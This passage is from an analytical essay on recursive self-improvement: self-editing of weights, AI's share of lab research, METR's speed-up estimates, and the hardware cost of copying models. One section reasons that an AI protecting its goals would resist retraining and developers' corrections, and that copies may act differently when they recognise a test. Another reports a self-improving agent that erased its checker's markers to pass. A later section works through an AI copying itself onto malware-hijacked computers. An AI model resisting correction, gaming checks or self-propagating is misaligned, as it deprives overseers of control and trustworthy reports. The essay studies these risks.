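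Cammarata is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for this kind of overlap and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in an improved version of an old image network are easy to interpret, whereas almost none were before. If he is right, finding the source of a weakness should become easier, but an editor would still have to know what to replace it with.

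Trial and error can make up for some of this ignorance, but it requires many tests when improvements are small. Suppose that a model gets 57% of problems right and an edit raises this to 58%. If the two versions answer separate sets of problems, each has to answer about 20,000 before the difference is twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same problems, as Fan and colleagues did, reduces this number. Trying many edits also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If a model tries 1,000 useless edits and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, it will accept about 25 of them. This is why the main experiment included a second set of practice problems that the model had no access to while it was working on an edit.

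### Keeping the same goals

An edit that improves a system's abilities may still work against its current goals. Suppose an AI that wants to protect forests is considering a change that would make it twice as capable. If the change also made it care more about timber profits, the improved system would be better at cutting the forests down. An AI with a lasting goal therefore has a reason to avoid changes that might alter that goal.

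How strong the reason is depends on the odds. Let the AI achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is, and 1 + *g* units if it improves and keeps the goal. With probability *q*, the change replaces the goal, and the new system does *L* units of damage to the old one. The change is worth making if

(1 − *q*)(1 + *g*) − *qL* > 1

which rearranges to

*q* < *g* / (1 + *g* + *L*)

If the new system would merely ignore the old goal (*L* = 0), an AI should accept up to a 50% risk of losing that goal to double its abilities, but only a 9% risk to improve them by a tenth. If the new system would do 10 units of damage, these limits fall to about 8% and 0.9%. The risk also accumulates, so a goal with a 1% chance of being lost at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

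Sotala suggested that a mind could protect its goals by trying to prove that a change leaves them intact, or by testing modified copies intensively. A proof needs an exact statement of the goal in terms of the weights, and nobody can write one for a language model. If a copy behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), and a copy that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it. Reading the copy's written reasoning helps less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

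Developers face the same uncertainty. Lindsey argues for interpretability research partly because Anthropic needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. If the company that runs the training can't reliably predict those effects, an AI trying to retrain itself probably can't either.

The simplest reply to this argument is that a language model may have no lasting goal to protect. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task has little reason to care about a later version's goals. A model might also care about its goals but overlook the risk to them, just as people take jobs that gradually change what they value.

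Another reply is that staying the same may not be an option. If the developer will replace the model in two months, the AI has to compare its edit with a successor that someone else designed. A rival that improves without hesitating could also leave a cautious AI with little influence over anything, including its forests. In both cases, the 1 unit on the right-hand side of the formula shrinks, so a larger risk becomes acceptable.

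An AI can also become more capable without changing its goals, by getting better tools, more hardware or better notes. This may be the strongest reply to the argument, because such improvements are available now and an agent can undo most of them. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to hesitate over retraining, but not over other ways of gaining power.

The hesitation also has a downside for people. An AI that preserves its goals by not retraining itself has the same reason to resist its developers' attempts to correct them.

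### Easier to edit than a brain

In the list that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom claims only that parameters are easier to vary in software than in living brains. This is true of neural networks. A researcher can copy a network, change one layer, test both versions on the same problems with the same random choices, and restore the original exactly if the change does harm. Nobody can do this with a brain.

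These experiments give much less support to the stronger idea that each improvement makes the next one easier. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so the improved model never edited itself. The sessions also produced only three submitted edits, and three edits of different quality would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. A better test would let the edited model run the next session and check whether it finds improvements that the original missed.

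## Improvement by building a better successor

A model that can't usefully edit its own weights can still help make a new model with better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models to help develop later ones. If each new model is better at this work than the last, progress could speed up without any model changing itself. This recursive improvement through successors is the main way the self-upgrading premise might hold for neural networks.

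### Improvement as research and development

Drexler (2019) described this route in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before language models could do much research. Drexler pointed out that AI systems come out of research and development, and that the technology improves faster as AI takes over more of the tasks involved. No agent has to modify itself for this to happen, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a single agent that rewrites itself until it far exceeds human ability. Drexler expected self-modifying agents to lose their value as they became easier to build, because by then ordinary research would probably have produced very capable AI.

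Drexler was largely right about the mechanism. When a Claude model works on its successor, it writes code or analyses results, and a separate training program produces the new weights. This avoids the main obstacle to self-editing, which is knowing which weights to change. But Drexler treated agents as just one product among many AI services, whereas AI companies now give much of their research work to general-purpose agents.

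Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can improve later AI. It can produce better designs, such as new architectures and chips. It can produce reusable data, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions, which developers can train the next model on. Groups of agents can also divide the work and use the resources they save to run more agents. They note that today's agents gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

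### How far AI does each step

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much of its research is done by AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

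By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. These figures rely on Claude's judgement of its own role, which may be off, so the rise is probably more informative than the level. The share of work also isn't a measure of speed-up. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

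Making a new model starts with ideas, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be good at finding them because it has solved open mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting results from neighbouring fields. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its central part, attention, already existed, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel also quotes Toby Ord's doubt that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that AI companies mostly need methods that work, whether or not anyone has a theory of them.

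Writing code is the step at which AI is furthest along. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. (Spending measures how much the researchers used the agents, and some of it may have produced little.)

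An idea then needs an experiment, usually training one small model with the new method and another without it. An agent can write the code and analyse the results, but it has to wait while the chips train the models. Suppose an experiment takes six days of a researcher's work and four days of computing. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 days to 4.6, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the work took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. A laboratory can run more experiments at once, but that takes more chips. Methods that help a small model can also fail in a large one, so promising ideas need bigger and slower tests.

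AI can do least to speed up the large training run that follows. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but a company that wants the best possible model will tend to use the freed computing power for more training. Faster chips would also help, but factories have to make them first.

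The last step is evaluation. A program can check mathematics and code, but a business strategy is much harder to evaluate, especially if the model's judgement is better than the evaluator's. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall recursive improvement. People already check only a small fraction of what agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

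### Programs that improve programs

Two systems from 2025 completed a small version of the whole loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) improves the software around a model without changing its weights. It starts with a simple coding agent, which proposes a change to its own code. The system tests the changed version on programming problems and adds it to a collection if it still works. The next round can start from any version in the collection, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a very good one.

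After 80 rounds, the share of problems the best agent solved had risen from 20% to 50% in one test of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% in another. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produced several solutions and chose among them. All the versions used the same kind of underlying model, so the gains came from using its existing abilities better.

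The name "Darwin Gödel Machine" refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test, which makes the method practical but lets a system cheat. When they asked it to stop an agent from reporting tool use that had never happened, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect the problem.

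AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system by Novikov and colleagues (2025), has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made an important piece of code for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed cuts a task's time by about 19%, so this code can have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power.

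Gemini therefore made its own training more efficient, which is literally recursive improvement. A 1% gain is far too small to drive an explosion by itself, though many such gains can add up. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to such incremental changes.

### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

Finding out whether the gains add up requires measuring a whole laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use.

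METR measured capabilities with an index based on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

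*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 1.7 figure matters more for recursive improvement than the 1.9 does, but it is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

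Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from a figure in that version.

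Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If AI speeds up only software progress, that progress has to accelerate by more than the overall pace does. Genewein and colleagues put software gains at three to six times a year. With training compute growing fourfold a year, software progress would have to be 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the required speedup at 2 to 3 times.

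Labour is also only one input to software progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, in the sense that

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

then a two- to threefold acceleration with the same chips takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. It would be as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside.

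Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

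METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks with clear answers, on which AI may have improved faster than on other tasks. Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that the results for public models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The trend is clearer when unreleased models are included.

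### When progress speeds itself up

A doubled pace of improvement may not double again. That depends on whether better AI produces improvements faster than they become harder to find.

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

*S* = *E*^*r*

To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort per month is proportional to *S*. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI supplies effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

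2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
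| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 1.3 years |

Taken literally, *r* = 1.2 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinite quality in about four and a half years because the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. No real system can reach infinite quality, and Genewein and colleagues expect limits to bend the curve into an S shape, though they say nobody knows where the bend is.

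Davidson and Houlden (2025) considered a range from the lowest to the highest value in the table, with a central estimate of 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with a long public record of improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed such evidence and argued that once AI can do AI research on its own, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

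The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. They come from periods when the number of researchers and the supply of chips both grew, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. *r* may also fall as software approaches the best that any program could do. Davidson and Houlden allowed for such a limit and estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would fit more than ten.

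### Whether chips limit research

The formula assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research output. That is too optimistic if experiments need chips and the supply of chips is fixed. Under Cotra's square-root rule, doubling the labour raises research output by only 41%, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. This correction applies only if the estimate of *r* doesn't already allow for a fixed supply of chips.

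The square-root rule is a guess about how far labour can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A high *σ* means clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing better experiments, and a low *σ* means they mostly can't. The table shows the growth in research output when only labour increases and the two inputs start out equally important.

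| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times |
| 1 (the square-root rule) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

At *σ* = 0.5, output can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. The same data support either result, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

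METR's measurement gives some new evidence about the ceiling. If software progress at Anthropic has become nearly three times as fast, the ceiling must be higher than 2. But at the lower figure of 1.4 for overall progress, software progress would need to be only about 1.8 times as fast, assuming software normally contributes half of the growth. A ceiling of 2 would allow that. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong this finding is.

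AI may also loosen the limit as it improves. More efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments, and better judgement about which ideas are promising makes some experiments unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues list both effects, but they say that even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

### The case for slower progress

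The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites research on computer chips, where maintaining the usual rate of improvement took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. An AI that improves itself would face the same difficulty, so its growth should slow.

*r* already includes rising difficulty, so rising difficulty alone doesn't settle the question. Even at *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more cumulative effort. In Thorstad's chip example, chip density doubled about 21 times over those years while research effort doubled about four times, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 5. If each doubling in density had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. The example shows that ideas got harder to find, but not that they got harder fast enough to stop such a feedback loop.

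His other argument is harder to answer. Hardware improved exponentially for decades, but chess programs' ratings rose only linearly. Doubling software quality lets the same chips do twice as much of the same work, but that doesn't make a system twice as good at judging a business plan. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability will keep growing in proportion to effective computing power or grow much more slowly. If it grows more slowly, ten quick doublings of software quality might produce an AI that is only moderately better at the things people care about.

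Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical that software alone can produce an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips. He gives a 10–20% chance that ten years' progress will happen in perhaps six months at some point in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Erdil is the most cautious of the three, but 10–20% is still a high probability for such an event.

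Critics also doubt that AI research has good enough tests for AI to work on it alone. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answers that some measures are general enough, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would be harder to fake than a programming score. But a developer would still have to combine them to decide which model is better, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's erased markers show how a system can satisfy a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

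Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions, including harder research, the evaluation problem, and the rising demand for money, chips and energy. A fourth is a shortage of good training text. Patel reports a study that compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the progress. The main gains came from better filtering and artificially generated text, and AI can help with both. A fifth friction is that neural networks may turn out to be the wrong foundation, and a sixth is that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones, although large groups of such models could still achieve a great deal.

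The seventh is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident, though competition between companies and countries could prevent it. People have more control over the building of a successor than they would over an agent that edits itself, because a leading model's successor needs a long training run on a large number of chips, and whoever controls those chips can refuse to start the run.

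## What it costs to copy a model and run it fast

Hardware limits how many copies of a trained model can run, as Bostrom and Sotala expected. They could not know how much hardware each copy would need, but for today's models, published specifications are enough for a rough estimate.

### Moving the file and loading it

In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training it took roughly two months on 4,000 chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in a little over 13 minutes.

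A copy of a model has all the abilities of the original. Sotala contrasts this with raising a person, who usually needs two or three decades before doing productive work. He cites an American estimate that the first 18 years alone cost $216,000 to $252,000.

Running a model quickly requires much faster memory than storing it does. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion weights to produce each token, and the chips have to read those weights each time. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so at one byte per weight, reading them would take seven seconds per token. The memory built into a current AI chip reads about 8 terabytes a second, so eight chips working together can read them in less than a millisecond. Different tokens use different weights, so the whole terabyte has to stay in this fast memory.

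A single server, such as NVIDIA's DGX B300, can hold the model. The DGX B300 has eight graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) with 2.1 terabytes of fast memory between them. It draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as nine or ten electric heaters.

Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at four bits each, so its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but that is for serving many users efficiently, and the minimum is lower. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which compresses most weights to about 2.5 bits, fits on a single server with eight older GPUs. Compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

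### How one loaded model serves many instances

A server can run many instances of a model at once by collecting the next step of, say, a hundred conversations into a batch and reading the weights once for the whole batch. The first instance needs a whole server, but the next few hundred can therefore share that server's remaining memory and computing power.

Each instance does need some memory of its own. For every token in its context, the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on an NVIDIA rack of 72 connected GPUs. A context of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes a token. At that rate, 128,000 tokens take up 4.5 gigabytes.

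The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the weights take half a terabyte at four bits each. The rest can hold about 46,000 short contexts or 2,900 long ones. Operators can fit more by moving the stored results of waiting instances to slower memory, as SemiAnalysis describes for long conversations, but the server then has to fetch them back. Instances that start from the same long text can also share one copy of the stored results for that text.

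The other limit is speed. Suppose *B* instances each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the time the rack takes is whichever is longer, the time for moving data or the time for computing:

*t* = max(869 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*) milliseconds

The 869 is the time spent reading the weights 1,000 times, which doesn't depend on the number of instances. Each instance's speed is 1,000 tokens divided by *t*.

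| Instances on the rack | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 instances, adding another slows the others only a little, because they share the reading of the weights. Past that point the chips are computing all the time, so each added instance slows all the others. An operator who wants each instance to run faster has to run fewer of them, and below about 870 this also reduces total output.

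Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 test runs and allowed for a common technique where a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them. The corrected estimate is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, which is enough to run about 11,000 instances at 35 tokens a second each.

Agents are more demanding than short conversations because their contexts keep growing. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with up to 200 turns and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The test increases the number of simultaneous agents until their output becomes too slow or too late. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents per GPU at a target of 30 tokens a second, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is about 4,100 agents across the rack's 72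 GPUs.

The same result is equivalent to 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 16 watts each. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The 16-watt figure understates the machine's power use, because the benchmark counts only the GPUs and their memory and leaves out cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Even at twice the power, energy would not limit copying much.

NVIDIA's H200, from the previous generation, did far worse, supporting 1.4 agents per GPU. Some of that gap may come from tuning, because NVIDIA supplied the settings for its new rack, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200.

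### Twelve thousand copies on hijacked computers

In 2012, Sotala estimated that one digital mind might spawn 12,000 copies of itself by taking over personal computers. He called the estimate relatively conservative. The number follows from other figures in his paper. Folding@home, a project that borrowed the spare time of volunteers' computers, got about 10¹⁵ operations a second from 290,000 machines, or 3.4 billion from each. Sotala assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as fast, that malware could control as many of them as the largest known network of hijacked machines (350,000), and that a mind would need 10¹³ operations a second:

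350,000 × 3.4 billion × 100 / 10¹³ ≈ 12,000

Each copy would then be spread over about 29 computers.

| Assumption | How it holds up for a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| A mind needs 10¹³ operations a second | Well. Kimi K2.6 needs about 2 × 10¹² to write 35 tokens a second, and more while it reads. |
| Home computers become 100 times as fast | Well, especially for those with a graphics card. |
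| Malware controls 350,000 computers | Doubtful. Another study he cites found that such networks rarely exceed a few thousand, and 3,000 would give about 100 copies. |
| Only processing power matters | Badly. Each of the 29 computers would have to hold 17 gigabytes of weights in memory. |
| A mind can run across separate computers | Badly. The machines would have to pass results along for every token. |

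The last assumption causes the most trouble. If each handover between home computers takes 25 milliseconds, a token that has to pass through 29 of them takes about 0.7 seconds even if the computing takes no time, so the copy would write at most 1.4 tokens a second. The GPUs in a rack avoid this delay because they have dedicated links. Home computers also get switched off. If each is available 90% of the time, all 29 are available at once only 5% of the time, so the copy would need a lot of spare machines.

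Sotala's operation count has held up well for a guess made before large language models existed. He was wrong to treat processing power as the scarce resource, because a large model is limited at least as much by the amount of fast memory and the speed of data transfer.

His estimate is more plausible for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 4 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits, so a single home computer can run it, and 350,000 computers could run 350,000 instances. Those instances would be much less capable than the leading models. A large model would need data-centre servers, whose owners have more reason to notice that someone else is using them.

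### How many instances today's chips could run

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 racks of its two Blackwell types, containing 3.4 million GPUs in total. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens a second these GPUs could generate if they all ran only Kimi K2.6. Dividing that estimate by 35 tokens a second per instance gives the number of instances they could run.

| Input for each 1,000 tokens written | Tokens per second, all racks | Instances |
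|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The agent benchmark allows a rough check on the middle row, since its average input is similar. About 1.5 million of the GPUs were GB300s, which could run 86 million agents at 57.5 agents each. The older type would add more, so the two methods agree fairly well.

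These are upper limits in one sense, because much of the world's hardware is used to train models or serve other ones. The leading closed models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same hardware would run fewer instances of them. However, the estimates count only Blackwell racks, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

The supply of chips has grown quickly since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total stock of AI computing power has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

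The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold by comparison. Computing speed alone is a poor guide to this capacity because an agent with a long context also depends on the size and speed of memory, both of which have improved a great deal in newer chips. By the end of 2026, the middle estimate of 170 million would reach about 790 million if it grew 4.6-fold, or 580 million at the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI projected in May.

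Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead start from projected shipments of fast memory, which currently limits chip production, and work out how many GPUs these could equip. They find that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of October 2026, or billions running cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so 100 million agents could work as many hours as 420 million people who each work 40.

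No single AI is likely to get all of this hardware, so the capacity of one site may matter more. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its next-generation Rubin GPUs. If each GPU ran only as many agents as a GB300 does, the site would run 2.3 million agents, slightly more than Walmart has employees. It could probably run many more. NVIDIA claims up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, though this is a vendor's best case and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it.

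Copying a model therefore costs money, and the number of copies is limited, though the limit is high. Epoch AI's indirect measures suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for two years while supply grew 3.4-fold a year, demand would be 100 times as large and supply only about 12 times. Anyone who wanted a million more instances would have to outbid customers who already use the chips.

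### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware gets cheaper (about 1.5-fold) and software gets more efficient (about threefold). At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have fallen even faster. Two studies they cite found that the price customers pay for a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold a year, respectively.

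The rate of decline depends on the ability in question, ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year according to Epoch AI. The fastest drops are probably weak evidence about work in general, since a developer can tune a small model to do well on one kind of test.

The best available model has not become cheaper in the same way, because developers keep making larger ones. Moonshot charged $4 for a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. It charges $15 for the same number from Kimi K3, which uses about three times as many weights for each token.

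Agents also use many more tokens than chatbots. An agent rereads its context at every turn, so it can process the same text a hundred times in a long session. Mistral published a comparison of coding models in which the average task took millions of tokens. Its own model used 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3, an open model with about the same score, so part of the cost comes from inefficiency that developers can reduce.

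People respond to cheaper tokens by giving agents more work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices customers pay. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and calculates that Meta's employees used about a million output tokens a day each.

The change in a task's cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. If the price falls to a fifth while the number of tokens triples, the task costs 40% less. If the number rises tenfold, the cost doubles. The extra tokens usually bring some benefit, such as more checking or the ability to do a harder task, so a higher bill doesn't mean that the old task has become more expensive.

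### What an hour of work costs

Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. That is $12 and $60 per million, including the cost of everything the agent reads. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second without a break produces 126,000 tokens in an hour, which costs about $1.50 with the first model and $7.60 with the second, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

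Both models date from the first half of 2026, and the current leading models may cost more. A company that runs its own model pays less than its customers do. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's prices are about twice the cost of serving its models.

Comparing hourly rates is fair only if both workers get the same amount done, so it is better to compare the cost of a complete piece of work. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. At $60 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $480, which is 160 times $3.

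If the expert spends half an hour writing down the problem and checking the answer, the total cost rises to $33, most of it for the expert's time, and the saving falls from 160-fold to about 15-fold. The comparison also covers only well-defined calculations, and a large part of a physicist's job is working out which calculation to do.

When failures are easy to spot, even an unreliable agent can be cheap. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time at $3 an attempt costs $12 per success on average. If only an expert can spot a failure, every attempt costs another $30 to check, and the average rises to $132 per success. The cost advantage is therefore greatest for work that a program can check.

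Low running costs also mean that an instance could pay for itself. Sotala pointed out that a digital mind allowed to earn money might not need to hijack anything. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people would keep copying a profitable worker until the wage fell to the cost of the hardware. Wages for skilled work are well above $7.60 an hour, which suggests that the number of instances could grow a lot before wages fall that far. If chips stay scarce, their price may rise to match the wage.

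### How fast a model thinks

In the list that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says processors are seven orders of magnitude faster than neurons. Almost none of this advantage carries over to the speed at which a language model thinks. When an instance writes 35 tokens a second, a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through about 57 million cycles per token, because each token takes an enormous amount of calculation and the chip is serving other instances at the same time.

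The machine's lead is smaller when we count only the steps that must happen in order. Bostrom noted that anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred such steps. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each token passes through them one after another. At 35 tokens a second, it runs through about 3,300 layers a second, about 33 times the brain's limit. The comparison is rough because each layer does several things in sequence and nobody knows how much a single neural step contributes to thought.

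At 35 tokens a second, a model writes about 1,600 words a minute. That is about ten times as fast as people speak, which is about 150 words a minute, and people type at perhaps 40. Epoch AI found similar speeds among the leading models of spring 2026, from 30 to 60 tokens a second.

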